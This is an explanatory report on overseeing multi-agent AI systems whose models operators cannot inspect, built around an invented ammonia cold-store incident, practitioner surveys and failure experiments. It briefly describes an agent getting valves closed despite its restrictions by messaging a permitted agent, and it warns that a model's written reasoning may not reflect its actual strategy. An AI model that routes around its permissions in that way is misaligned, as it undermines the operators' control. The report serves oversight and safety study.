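# Governing and auditing systems of AI agents whose internal logic operators cannot inspect

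## What the operator of a system of AI agents can and cannot see

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model plans a task, acts on it through other programs, observes the result and repeats. Organisations that began with single agents for office work have started to link several of them, so that one agent's output becomes another's instruction. The same software can send commands to pumps, valves and compressors as easily as to a calendar. The organisation that runs the system, called its operator, is responsible for the effects. But the operator usually did not build the model, cannot read the computation inside it, and may find after an accident that no single agent's behaviour fully explains what happened. Governing and auditing these systems means deciding how far to trust them under those conditions. The decision is hardest for equipment that could injure someone if it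 received a wrong command, and it depends on what evidence, if any, would justify putting agents in charge of that equipment.

### How an agent works and how agents connect

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, divides an agent into three parts. The large language model does the planning, taking in text and producing text. The harness is the program that runs the model in a loop. It turns the model's output into an action, such as a database query or a command to a valve, and the result back into text for the next round. The scaffold is other software that gives the model tools, memory and access to outside services. A fixed script that calls a language model at one step does not count as an agent, because it lacks the loop and so cannot try another approach when the first one fails.

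In each round the model works from its context, which is the instructions, earlier steps, messages and tool results that the harness supplies as text. An operator that runs its own harness can therefore keep a copy of everything that went into the model and everything that came out. An operator that buys a finished agent as a service has only the records the supplier chooses to pass on, because the supplier runs the harness.

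A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents whose actions or messages affect one another. The simplest arrangement is a chain, in which each agent works on the output of the one before. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) uses an imaginary manufacturer to illustrate how an error can pass down a chain. A forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units on a bar chart as 105,000. The purchasing agent then places rush orders for ten times the material the factory needs, and the planning agent after it receives the inflated figure.

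In another arrangement, a coordinating agent splits a job into parts, hands them to specialised agents and assembles the results. The specialists generally see only their own part, so none of them can tell if the coordinator has divided the job badly. Agents can also work as peers, with none in charge. Some groups of peers discuss a single problem together. In others, each agent has its own ongoing job, such as managing stock, shipping or suppliers, and messages the others only when one job affects another. These agents' goals suit their own jobs but may not suit the system as a whole.

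Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups, and reported that in mid-2026 organisations rarely connected agents by design. Many had several agents, which might interact by accident through a shared document or calendar. Coding tools did start worker agents to handle sub-tasks in parallel, and some customer-service systems passed a query from a routing agent to a specialist agent, usually with the full context and only one agent active at a time. The sample was small, and Reid and colleagues call it a snapshot. The uses they found were in office work, programming and customer service, not in running plant machinery.

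### A cold store with three agents

In this invented example, a frozen-food warehouse is cooled by an ammonia refrigeration plant. Three compressors draw ammonia vapour from the coolers in the storage rooms, raise its pressure and push it into two condensers on the roof, where fans remove the heat and the vapour turns back into liquid. Ammonia is an efficient refrigerant, but it is toxic, and a large leak can kill. If the compressors deliver more heat than the condensers can remove, the pressure between them rises.

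In a conventional plant, controllers, plant staff and safety functions divide the work. Controllers are small industrial computers that read a temperature or pressure many times a second and adjust a valve or motor to keep it at a set value. Plant staff choose those values, decide which machines run, arrange repairs and respond to alarms. A safety function works independently of both. In the cold store, it is a high-pressure cutout, a switch with its own pressure sensor that stops the compressors when the pressure passes a fixed limit, overriding any command from the controllers or staff.

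The owners of this plant have handed much of the staff's work to three agents, all running on one vendor's model, and have not changed the controllers or the cutout. A monitoring agent watches the sensors and sends reports to the other two. A scheduling agent decides when the compressors run, to save on electricity. A maintenance agent orders repairs and closes valves to take equipment out of service.

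At nine one morning, the maintenance agent closes the valves around a condenser so that a technician can replace a bearing. Its instructions allow this when no more than one compressor is running, and only one is. At eleven the price of electricity drops. The scheduling agent, which may start compressors whenever the pressure is normal, checks that it is and starts the other two to chill the store before the expensive evening hours. All three compressors now feed the one condenser still in service. Within minutes the pressure reaches the limit and the cutout stops all three.

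Nobody is hurt. An engineer who compares the two sets of instructions will spot the missing rule and add it, but finding such gaps in advance is harder. If each of the three agents has twenty permitted kinds of action, there are 1,200 pairs of actions by different agents to check, not counting differences in timing or combinations of three. The two agents also did not need to exchange a message to cause the problem. Reid and colleagues count any channel through which one agent affects another as a link between them. In a refrigeration plant the pipework is such a channel, and its effects would not appear in a record of messages alone.

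### Three sources of opacity

The physical cause of the pressure rise is clear. The operator also needs to know why the scheduling agent started the compressors when it did, because the answer determines whether to repair the instructions, the monitoring agent's reports, the model, or the division of work among the agents. Opacity means that the operator cannot find this reason by inspecting the system's internal logic. It arises because vendors keep information secret, the network's computation is hard to interpret, and the reasons are spread across several agents.

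*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025), a legal study of what happens when people delegate to machines, describes current agents as black boxes in both an institutional and a technical sense. The institutional sense is vendor secrecy. Outsiders have only limited information about how the leading companies design and test their systems, and Kolt noted that they could not examine the training data of the main models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. This was true of Meta even though it let outsiders download the weights of its Llama models, which are the numbers set during training that determine how a model responds. Secrecy can therefore be partial, and an operator may have a model's weights without knowing what data it was trained on.

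Kolt's technical sense concerns the computation itself. Developers know the architecture of their models thoroughly, but that knowledge does not explain why a particular input led to a particular command. In January 2025, Kolt judged the systematic study of how language models operate to be in its infancy and observed that attempts to reverse-engineer them dealt mainly with "toy models", far smaller than commercial ones. Researchers have since applied such methods to commercial models as well, so that observation is out of date. But a company can still have all of a model's weights and be unable to tell from them why it issued a particular command.

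The reasons for an outcome become scattered only when agents work together. Reid and colleagues use the term "distributed multi-agent state" for cases where the reasoning and decisions behind an outcome are spread across several contexts and handoffs (the points where one agent passes a task to another), and no single record contains them all. In the cold store, the closed condenser appeared only in the maintenance agent's context and the electricity price only in the scheduling agent's.

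These sources are independent, so removing one leaves the others in place. For example, if the operator replaces the vendor's hosted model with one that it can download and run itself, it can freeze the version, test the same input a thousand times and invite researchers to examine the model. But the weights are still billions of unlabelled numbers, and the reasons for the shutdown are still in two places.

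Suppose instead that someone invents a perfect method of interpreting networks. The vendor may refuse to let the operator use it. If the vendor agrees, the operator will correctly learn that the maintenance agent closed the valves because only one compressor was running, and that the scheduling agent started two more because power was cheap and the pressure was normal. Each explanation is complete for its own command, but neither includes the combination of closed valves and extra compressors. Merging the three agents into one would put all the facts in a single context, but it would also remove any separation between the agents and leave the operator with a secret, uninterpretable model at the centre of the plant.

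Scattering is partly a record-keeping problem. Reid and colleagues distinguish cases where the record has gaps, cases where it is complete but the decisive step is hard to find, and cases where no decisive step exists because the harm grew out of many individually reasonable actions. Better records help with the first two. In the third, they argue, the harm can be attributed only to the participating agents as a group. The cold store is a small example, and an engineer could still reconstruct what happened from two hours of logs from three agents. With more agents and longer exchanges, that reconstruction becomes a burden even if every log is readable.

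### Visibility, explainability and interpretability

Writers on AI use the words visibility, explainability and interpretability loosely, so an operator buying monitoring software does well to ask which of them a product provides. Visibility means knowing which agents are acting, what they do and on whose authority. In the cold store, a log entry provides visibility by showing that the maintenance agent closed two valves at nine o'clock under a certain work order. Explainability means being able to give an account of a decision that a person can follow, for example that the bearing was worn and one condenser was enough for one compressor. Interpretability is how far a person can trace the computation inside the model that produced the command.

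An operator can see a great deal of what agents do while understanding almost nothing about how the underlying models work. Kolt argues that legal and technical tools can improve visibility considerably even while the models remain poorly understood, and mentions proposals for agent identifiers, real-time surveillance and logging. In Kolt's account, visibility lets people identify problems, step in, and check whether the measures against those problems work. Agents are in some respects easier to observe than human employees, because their designers can make them record everything they do and researchers can run experiments on them that nobody could run on people.

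Explanations need more caution. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they act, and this text appears to show how the model reached its decision. Reid and colleagues warn that it can differ from the strategy the model actually uses, though they still rate it among the best tools available for understanding a decision. An explanation is therefore evidence of uncertain quality about the model's computation, and an operator who treats it as a record of that computation confuses explainability with interpretability.

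### Four practices under strain

Limited visibility matters because much of ordinary management depends on seeing what agents do. Reid and colleagues identify four practices that become harder when agents interact: attribution, authorisation, oversight and evaluation. They chose these four based on published research and the industry consultations, and they don't claim to have measured how often each one breaks down. The four categories still show where problems arise in the cold store.

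Attribution assigns causal responsibility for an outcome to agents and to their principals, the people or organisations they act for. An operator running one agent can do this by keeping records, but an operator running three has to reconstruct the chain of actions that led to the outcome. After the pressure rise, the operator will find two agents that each followed instructions.

Authorisation ensures that every agent acts under a mandate, but in the cold store case the mandates were valid and the result was still dangerous. Delegation can also let an agent get around its restrictions. The monitoring agent isn't permitted to close valves, but it can send a message to the maintenance agent, which is. If the maintenance agent treats any message from another agent as a legitimate order, the monitoring agent can get valves closed despite the restriction. Security engineers call this the confused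 deputy problem, and it long predates language models.

Oversight keeps the agents' activity visible to responsible people in a form they can interpret, and in time to intervene. More agents mean more actions and messages to follow. Kolt recalls the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning about machines that act so fast and irrevocably that people lack the data to intervene before the action is complete. In the cold store, a supervisor had two hours to notice the closed condenser, and a few minutes once the compressors had started.

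Evaluation establishes whether the system is fit for its purpose, before use and throughout its life. The scheduling agent would have passed a test with both condensers open, and the maintenance agent would have passed a test with one compressor running. As Reid and colleagues wrote in their 2025 report, "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents". This holds as logic, though the evidence from controlled experiments is a separate matter. The 1,200 pairs suggest how much is missed by testing agents separately.

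Human organisations face similar problems. Plants run by people use permits to work, on which staff record what equipment is out of service before anyone starts a machine that depends on it, and the cold store's owners could have required the same of their agents. Reid and colleagues agree that extending familiar practices such as minimal permissions, separated duties and audit trails is much of the answer. They see two differences between agents and human staff that matter for machinery. Agents act faster than human procedures for raising an alarm, and a flaw in a specification recurs in every copy of the agent that runs from it, whereas employees who think independently would rarely all make the same mistake at once.

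### How far the operator's authority reaches

An operator's options for dealing with these strains depend on who governs the other agents. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum set of common rules that binds any two interacting agents. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent and can impose any controls it chooses. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents into a shared setting under agreed rules, and each controls only its own agents. In open environments, agents interact without a central authority, and distrust is the sensible default between unfamiliar agents.

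The cold store as described falls in the singular governance tier, where the operator's position is strongest, but all three sources of opacity are still present. The tiers measure the operator's authority over the system and reveal little about how well the operator can understand it. Reid and colleagues class a deployment as singular even when an outside vendor runs the model, because they regard the operator and vendor as jointly deploying one agent. The cold store's owners can switch off any agent, even if they cannot find out why it closed a valve.

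They can also lose that position without noticing. If the electricity company offers an agent that negotiates running times with the scheduling agent under a common contract, the system has become federated. If the maintenance agent buys parts on the open web, it may deal with agents whose owners nobody knows. Reid and colleagues warn in particular about systems whose designers expected them to deal with a human. A parts supplier that used to answer orders by hand may start using an agent, and the system then includes an agent the operator does not control. No one can reliably force the supplier to disclose this, because an undeclared agent can use the same order form or mailbox as a person.

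## Surveys and interviews: why pilots stop short of production

Many pilots of AI agents never reach production. A pilot is a limited trial of a system on real work, and a system is in production once people rely on it routinely. One possible reason pilots stop is opacity, since a manager may refuse to approve a system whose decisions nobody can trace. But a pilot can also end because it saves too little money, the company's data are disorganized, or the agent is expensive to connect to older software.

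To separate these causes, researchers would have to follow a group of pilots from the start and record why each one ended. In the main studies from 2025 and 2026, researchers instead asked practitioners how they build and use agents and what gets in the way. The answers bear on opacity only indirectly and come mostly from office work and software development.

### Agents that reach users

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, studied how companies build the agents they release. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 development teams and collected 306 survey responses from people who build agents. The main results cover the 86 responses that described an agent in production or in a pilot. Respondents could skip any question, so some percentages are based on far fewer answers.

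Of the 60 respondents who reported how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes, 68% said ten at most and 47% said fewer than five. Of the 31 who described how they evaluate results, 74% relied on people to check them. About half used another language model as a judge, usually alongside human reviewers. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams worked without a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known correct answers. Seventeen used closed models, whose vendors do not release the weights.

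The interviewed teams had greatly limited their agents' autonomy to get this far. Sixteen had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance, and the only team that let its agent explore freely did so in an isolated test environment. One team's agent investigates software faults and writes a report for an engineer, but has no permission to change the running system. Another team's agent proposes an action, and an engineer carries it out.

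The teams' choice of models suggests that opacity alone doesn't keep agents out of production. Seventeen teams accepted a model they could not inspect, generally because it did best in their own trials, and then focused on checking its output and limiting what it could do. The three teams with open models chose them to save money on large workloads or to keep sensitive data in-house. Pan and colleagues don't report any team choosing an open model so that it could inspect it.

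This approach works when someone can check the output before it has any effect. Two thirds of the 53 respondents who answered a question about speed could wait minutes or longer for a result, which leaves time for a check. In the cold store, having the supervisor approve each command would have helped only if the supervisor had remembered the closed valves when asked to approve starting the compressors.

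Pan and colleagues use "deployed" for both pilots and production systems, and six of their 20 interview cases were pilots, so their study cannot show what share of pilots reach production. Dividing 86 by 306 does not give that share, because the other 220 responses are not a count of failed pilots. The sample also leans towards the researchers' professional networks and, for the interviews, towards the Americas. Pan and colleagues advise against reading the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

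Abandoned pilots are missing from the data, which is a harder problem. Research prototypes in the full survey ran for many more steps than the deployed agents. Teams may cut autonomy before release, or agents with little autonomy may be more likely to reach production, and the survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Technical performance, which includes reliability, was the main difficulty for 38% of respondents, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. The survey may understate how often approval is the main obstacle, because it asked developers, and those whose agents had failed to win approval would probably not have been among the 86 respondents.

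Reliability is also a separate problem from opacity, because an operator that can recognise failures can measure how often a system fails without knowing why. Seven of the 20 teams lacked adequate test sets and relied on expert review while building them. One team's agent prepares requests for insurance approval, and the team learns of a mistake only when money is lost or a patient's approval is late. The team could not learn which requests the insurer will accept by inspecting the model.

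### The verification gap in industrial software teams

*Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) looks more directly at agents that work in trials but do not enter regular use. It draws on interviews with 16 practitioners from 12 companies, several of which are under safety regulation. The study covers how these companies develop software, so its findings do not extend directly to plant control.

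They placed each company on a scale from 0 to 5 according to the most advanced practice it had built into its production work. Seven companies were at level 1, where staff use company-provided AI assistants. Four were at level 2, where agents are responsible for limited tasks such as reviewing code or analysing fault logs. One was at level 3, where agents pass subtasks to one another under human direction. None had reached level 4, where agents produce complete software from a general description, or level 5, where they also monitor and repair it.

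Four of the 12 had experimental systems that went beyond their production practice. In one safety-regulated company, several agents assessed risk together by breaking malfunction scenarios into parts, judging the severity of each and producing a table of requirements, which a person then evaluated. The system stayed experimental because safety-related use required documented limits on its behaviour, which the company could not supply for a system that may respond differently to the same input. A participant said that engineers in such fields need to know a tool's bugs and weaknesses before they can use it every day.

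Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues group the obstacles into four barriers:

- **Context management.** A company's knowledge is scattered across code, documents and regulations, and an agent can take in only part of it at once.
- **Proprietary content.** Models perform worse on internal programming languages, hardware and procedures that were rare in their training data.
- **Non-determinism and qualification.** Behaviour varies between runs, and the available tests cannot establish that an output does what its requester intended.
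- **Data confidentiality.** Some information may not leave the premises, which often forces a company to use smaller and less capable local models.

They combine these into what they call a capability–deployment verification gap, the difference between what an agent can do in a trial and what the company can verify well enough to use. The gap has two parts. Information asymmetry means the agent lacks knowledge that determines whether its output is appropriate. Qualification absence means the company has no automated way to establish at scale that the output is acceptable. People can still make that judgement, but they become a bottleneck as the agents produce more. One safety-regulated company required two evaluators for each code review.

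Information asymmetry means that the agent lacks facts about the company. Making the model easier to interpret would not supply those facts, because it addresses opacity, the company's lack of facts about the agent.

The absence of qualification is more closely related to opacity, though again they are separate problems. A reviewer can compare code with its purpose without knowing how a model works, so opacity has little to do with that part of the gap. Opacity does contribute where there are too many possible outputs to check, because insight into the model might then support a general limit on behaviour.

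Two of the companies had put connected agents into regular use despite these barriers. At a level 2 company, agents reviewed code together, and the reported time to resolve a bug fell from days or weeks to hours. The level 3 company had a single cloud platform and little old software to work around. Even there, errors could spread through longer exchanges, and people had to judge whether the results made sense. All of this comes from interviews, not direct observation, and the researchers spoke to only one person at four of the large companies.

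### Certifying software that a model helped to write

Embedded software is the code inside devices such as engine controllers and industrial machines, where a failure can injure someone. For *Agentic Pipelines in Embedded Software Engineering*, Sun and Staron (2026) held group interviews with ten senior experts from four companies in communications, electronics, energy control and machinery. The companies were exploring AI tools for writing and testing embedded software. The study does not cover language models controlling the finished devices.

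Established certification frameworks assume a repeatable path from requirements to code. A language model makes that path less predictable because the same prompt can produce different code on another day or with another version of the model. One expert said it was unclear how to certify agentic systems while the models keep changing. Another said of products that need a decade of support, "We can check in the compiler from ten years ago, but not the LLM."

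Much of this trouble comes from the vendor's control over the model. A vendor can alter or withdraw a model that a manufacturer used years earlier, leaving the manufacturer unable to reproduce its own work. Some of the companies that Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues studied host local models partly to keep versions stable, but these models are less capable and no easier to interpret.

Once a model has written a program, engineers can read it, test it and install the same version in every device, so they can judge the code separately from the model. They cannot do this with an agent that issues live commands to a plant, because there is no finished program to examine. Approving an agent that controls equipment directly is therefore probably harder than the embedded-software findings suggest.

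Sun and Staron identified fourteen challenges, including certification, unclear ownership of generated code, poor communication between departments and staff anxiety about their jobs. At one company, developers hesitated to try the tools because experimenting made them look less productive under the company's own measures, a problem that better insight into the model would do little to solve.

### The risk assessor's problem

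According to Reid and colleagues, conventional risk management requires assessors to list the full scope of each new activity and assess it before it begins. Assessors can do this for a payroll program, but not for an agent that chooses its own steps towards a broad goal and may not behave the same way twice. Reid and colleagues write that many agentic systems never get past experimentation because assessors will not authorise them. This explanation is plausible, but they give no count of such refusals, so it is unclear how common they are.

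They say the usual solution is to restrict the agent's actions until they fit a conventional assessment. This agrees with what Pan and colleagues heard from developers, most of whom had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. The agent can then do only narrow, procedural work, which rules out many of the uses that made it attractive.

A restricted list of permitted actions is easy to write for the cold store and would solve the assessor's formal problem. But the assessor also needs to know which combinations of those actions are dangerous in which states of the plant.

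The difficulty of listing an agent's possible actions is also separate from opacity. Nobody can list every game a chess program might play, even if its code is entirely readable. But an engineer can use readable code to show a general limit instead, such as that the program never makes an illegal move. The assessor of an opaque agent can neither list everything it might do nor derive such limits from the way it works.

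Employees' thinking is also hard to inspect, and nobody lists everything they might do. Companies rely on their training, their record of past work and their answerability for mistakes. Reid and colleagues raise the possibility of treating an agent like an apprentice, with evidence accumulating over time, which resembles the staged release used with testing. They also suggest that assessors could approve an agent's individual plans instead of the agent itself. But an agent cannot answer for its actions or suffer a penalty, so the comparison with an apprentice applies to evidence, not accountability.

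The surveys and interviews contain little direct evidence about groups of agents. Reid and colleagues found that organisations rarely connected agents by design in mid-2026, so few pilots of such systems existed. Most of the evidence concerns single agents and fixed sequences of tasks, so it cannot show whether assessors reject multi-agent systems because the reasons for an outcome are scattered across several agents.

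### Returns, running costs, data and integration

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the consultancy McKinsey that allows a partial test of the financial explanations. The survey drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries in May and June 2026. McKinsey did not ask why pilots stopped, so the test depends on comparing answers to other questions.

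Only 37% of respondents attributed any operating profit to AI, about the same share as a year earlier. Yet the share who reported scaling agents in at least one part of the business rose from 27% to 40% at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, while it stayed at about 22% at smaller ones. Weak returns evidently did not stop large companies from expanding their use of agents, though they may have discouraged smaller companies. The profit question covered all kinds of AI, not only agents, and 80% of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, which may be reason enough for a company to continue.

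Running costs, such as fees for using a model, had a limited effect. About 20% of respondents said these costs had constrained their organisation's use of AI, and about 10% said they had constrained its use of agents. Running costs do not include the work of connecting an agent to existing systems.

The interviews offer better evidence than McKinsey's survey about data and integration problems, which would remain even if every model were fully interpretable. Five of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed said that older systems, with their security and compliance requirements, had limited what the agent could do or where they could use it. Five teams saw more errors as tasks became more complex, especially where the agent had to combine different kinds of data. Scattered and poorly organised knowledge is also the core of the context barrier that Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues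 describe.

IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that in McKinsey's survey, 12% of respondents were scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management and 10% in software engineering, but only 3% in manufacturing. These are shares of all respondents, including those at banks and law firms with no factories, which explains some of the difference. The manufacturing figure also does not separate agents that operate machines from agents that, for example, prepare production schedules.

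Manufacturing was nevertheless among the functions where respondents most often reported that AI had reduced costs, so weak returns are a less convincing explanation for the scarcity of agents there. Companies may instead be cautious about safety, or older kinds of AI, which the cost question also covered, may already do the useful work.

### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

Fortune (2025) reported in August that about 5% of AI pilot programmes achieve rapid revenue growth and that most of the rest have little or no measurable effect on profit. The finding comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary report from Project NANDA at MIT. The report draws on a review of more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviews with representatives of 52 organisations, and 153 survey responses from senior leaders at four conferences. Fortune instead cited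 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees.

The figure of 95% comes from a chart of how many organisations had reached each stage with two kinds of tool:

| Kind of tool | Investigated | Piloted | Successfully implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose language models, such as ChatGPT | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Embedded or task-specific tools | 60% | 20% | 5% |

The 5% is a share of all organisations, most of which had never run a pilot of a task-specific tool. Only 20% had run one, so the chart implies that one in four of those organisations succeeded, a failure rate of 75%. For general-purpose tools, Challapally and colleagues put the success rate at about 83%. They also use the 5% inconsistently, variously applying it to organisations whose tools reached production, pilots that earned millions and organisations that got any return at all.

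Challapally and colleagues also use a demanding and subjective definition of success. They counted a task-specific tool as successfully implemented if users or executives said it had a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. A tool that staff used every day with a small benefit would not qualify. Challapally and colleagues call the figures directionally accurate and warn that they come from individual interviews, that sample sizes vary and that definitions of success may differ between organisations. If the 5% is a share of the 52 organisations interviewed, it represents two or three of them.

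The report attributes most failures to tools that do not learn from feedback or fit the way people work. Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals GenAI Divide* (2025) notes that Project NANDA itself develops protocols for agents that can learn. The report's only named reviewer, Pradyumna Chari, is also one of its authors. Neither fact makes the findings wrong, but both, along with the small sample, are good reasons to wait for an independent study before relying on the number.

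The report does not support citing the 95% figure as proof that opacity stops pilots. Challapally and colleagues say it is a mistake to blame model quality, legal concerns, data and risk for holding AI back. Their own ratings fit poorly with this view, since respondents put concern about output quality second, after unwillingness to adopt new tools. The five barriers on their chart do not include risk approval or the inability to inspect a model, so the ratings cannot show how much either matters. Much of heavy industry also had few pilots that could have failed in early 2025. Challapally and colleagues found almost no adoption in energy and materials companies, though they noted maintenance pilots in advanced industries.

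### How much of the difficulty opacity explains

None of these studies supports an estimate of what percentage of stalled pilots is due to opacity. In office work and ordinary software development, opacity appears to be a contributing cause but seldom the main one. Teams there put opaque models into production whenever a person or a test can catch a bad output in time. They struggle more with unreliable results, scattered information and older systems. Opacity affects how they design what they release more than whether they release anything, because short runs and human checks partly make up for the lack of any other assurance.

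Opacity probably matters much more in safety-regulated work, because approval depends on documented limits that nobody can yet derive from a model's internals. The evidence for this is narrow, consisting mainly of one company's stalled risk-assessment system, the views of ten embedded-software experts and the refusals that Reid and colleagues describe but do not count. In each case opacity is mixed with variation between runs, changing model versions or the range of possible actions. A fully interpretable agent would still present some of those problems, although its operator would have a better chance of proving limits on its behaviour.

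Office teams can tolerate opaque agents because an engineer can reject a bad report or faulty code before anyone uses it. Plants also lack this safeguard, because a command to a compressor takes effect at once, and its safety may depend on a valve that another agent closed two hours earlier.

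## Controlled experiments: how groups of agents fail

A plant operator who lets agents act without a human check needs to know how often connected agents fail, and whether adding more agents helps or hurts. Researchers can study this by giving the same task to different groups of agents many times and changing one feature at a time. Most of these experiments use questions with known answers, because someone has to mark the results. Few involve machinery, even in simulation.

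### Chains and votes

Suppose a task passes through twenty handoffs, each of which succeeds 98% of the time. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the whole task has about a 67% chance of success (0.98²⁰). Raising that to 95% would require each handoff to succeed about 99.7% of the time.

The task succeeds considerably more often when later agents correct errors. If they catch and repair half of the errors, it succeeds about 82% of the time, and if they catch and repair nine in ten, about 96%.

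The 67% figure also assumes that errors are independent, so it is too low for a chain whose errors bunch together. Errors often bunch because a confusing work order may cause several agents to make mistakes in one run, while other runs go smoothly. In the extreme case, where every error falls in the same 2% of runs, the chain succeeds 98% of the time.

Correlated failure, in which several agents make the same mistake at once because they share a model, data or instructions, makes a majority vote less reliable. Suppose three agents answer the same question and each errs 5% of the time. The majority is wrong only if at least two agents are. If their errors are independent, the probability of this is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%, so the vote removes about six in seven errors. But if the agents always err on the same questions, the majority is wrong 5% of the time, and the operator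 pays for two extra answers without gaining any reliability.

### Redundancy and the independence assumption

In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) build a system on the voting calculation. They work for Lyzr, which sells software for building agents. The name comes from a manufacturing standard that allows 3.4 defects per million opportunities. Their system splits a task into the smallest possible steps and has several models answer each step in parallel. It then groups the answers that mean the same thing and chooses the largest group. If the vote is close, it asks for more answers.

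If each agent errs 5% of the time, the formula gives an error rate of about 0.1% for five voters and about one in a million for thirteen, which is well within the standard. Patel, Surendira and colleagues report trying the system on financial documents, customer-support routing and contracts. They say it was 14,700 times as reliable as a single agent and took 47% longer, but cost 80% less because the voters could be cheap models.

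This approach appeals to operators who cannot inspect their models, because they can count the models' votes without understanding how the models work. Engineers have long combined unreliable parts into reliable systems, and Patel, Surendira and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 in which taking the most common of several answers from a language model clearly improved its results on mathematics problems.

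Their proof assumes that errors are independent. They justify this by running the models with different random seeds and temperatures, settings that control the randomness of a model's output. They also analyse what happens if errors are correlated, so the disagreement is over how much correlation there can be before the system becomes less reliable than promised.

A simple calculation suggests that even a small share of common errors would keep voting from meeting the standard of 3.4 errors in a million. Suppose that each agent errs 5% of the time, and that one tenth of those errors come from a shared cause that misleads every agent at once. A vote cannot correct a mistake that all the voters make, so thirteen voters would err about 0.5% of the time, or 5,000 times in a million. To meet the standard, shared causes could account for only about one in 20,000 of each agent's errors.

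Different random seeds alone don't guarantee that a majority vote will be more accurate than a single agent. If every agent answers the easy nine questions in ten correctly, and each agent's answer to the hard tenth is an independent coin toss, each agent errs 5% of the time. The majority is also wrong on half of the hard questions, however many agents vote, so the group errs 5% of the time too.

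Patel, Surendira and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that a model errs less than half the time on any suitable step. For steps where it errs more often, they recommend splitting the step further or using a better model. The operator would first have to identify those steps, which can't be done from an average error rate.

They also assume that agents which go wrong tend to give different wrong answers, so that no wrong answer gets enough support to win. This is reasonable for the total on an invoice, which can be wrong in thousands of ways. Their upper limit on the chance that all the mistaken agents agree is 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of possible answers. When the question is whether to open or close a valve, n is 2 and the limit is 1, which offers no protection, because all the agents that are wrong must give the same answer. Many commands to machinery are also choices between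 two options.

The reported 14,700-fold improvement also deserves some caution. It equals a 5% error rate divided by 3.4 in a million. A tester would need about 880,000 consecutive error-free steps, each checked against a known answer, to confirm such a low rate with 95% confidence by observation alone.

Using models from several vendors, as this system can, should reduce errors that come from a shared model, but it does not reduce errors that come from shared information. If the cold store's owners replaced the scheduling agent with thirteen agents from thirteen vendors, all of them would get the same readings of normal pressure and low electricity prices and vote to start the compressors. Voting protects against slips in handling information, but it cannot supply a fact that none of the voters has, such as that the condenser is closed.

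### Safe agents in an unsafe combination

In the cold store, no agent made an error in the sense of these calculations. The plant's condition after each possible action shows how it failed anyway:

| | Both condensers open | One condenser open |
|---|---|---|
| **One compressor running** | Safe: the starting point | Safe: only the maintenance agent has acted |
| **Three compressors running** | Safe: only the scheduling agent has acted | Unsafe: both agents have acted |

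Each agent's rule depends on something that the other agent controls, and either action removes the condition that made the other one safe.

Reid and colleagues claim only that a collection of safe agents is not automatically safe, so one such example is enough to prove their point. It does not show that groups of agents are usually dangerous. Testing agents one at a time is still useful, because it would catch a maintenance agent that closed the wrong valves.

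Designers can also combine agents safely if each agent's rule holds no matter what the other agents do. If the scheduling agent had to confirm that both condensers were open before starting a second compressor, there would have been no incident that morning. But a check alone may not be enough, because two agents can check at the same moment, both find the conditions right, and both act. Railways handle the same problem by reserving a stretch of track for one train before letting it enter.

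Checks and reservations protect only the conditions designers know about, but an agent that chooses its own steps may rely on a valve, a file or a message that no designer expected it to use.

### What researchers find in failed runs

Experiments can show what kinds of interaction cause trouble in practice. The raw material is usually the trace, the linked record of all the steps, messages and tool calls that belong to one task. Mert Cemri and colleagues, in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), assembled more than 1,600 annotated traces from seven software frameworks for building multi-agent systems. According to the summary by Patel, Surendira and colleagues, they identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups:

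- **System design.** The system sends a task to the wrong agent, for example, or handles an error badly.
- **Misalignment between agents.** Communication breaks down, or agents pursue conflicting objectives.
- **Task verification.** No agent checks the result properly, so an error passes down the chain.

Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone would not remove these failures, and that a group of capable agents could still fail if it was poorly organised. They also observed that a single agent often did better than a multi-agent system running on the same model. Both findings date from 2025, and models have improved greatly since. The classification describes failures in the frameworks they collected, so it cannot be used to estimate the failure rate of a carefully designed system.

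The groups do show how much of the problem voting would not fix. Voting is a form of verification. If a coordinating agent has divided a job badly, or an earlier agent has left out a fact, every voter receives the same faulty question.

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents debate questions in finance, medicine, ethics, programming and other subjects. In a debate, each agent first answers alone, then reads the others' answers and reasoning and answers again, for several rounds. Of 7,300 tasks, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and 3,211 of those had gone beyond one round. A language model sorted these failed debates into categories, giving each debate as many labels as the evidence supported.

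To check the categories, three people who had not yet seen the scheme described what went wrong in each of 200 failed debates. About 93% of the errors they described matched one of the scheme's detailed categories. The automatic labels also agreed well with labels people assigned afterwards.

About 95% of the failed debates contained a failure to recover from or correct an error, but this is almost true by definition of a debate that ends with a wrong answer. A comparison with 500 successful debates is more informative. About 91% of the successful debates also contained at least one error, and faulty reasoning was equally common in both sets, at 35%. The large differences were in how the agents handled mistakes. They agreed too early in 71% of the failures and 20% of the successes, and they persisted with a wrong interpretation of the question in 60% of the failures and 8% of the successes.

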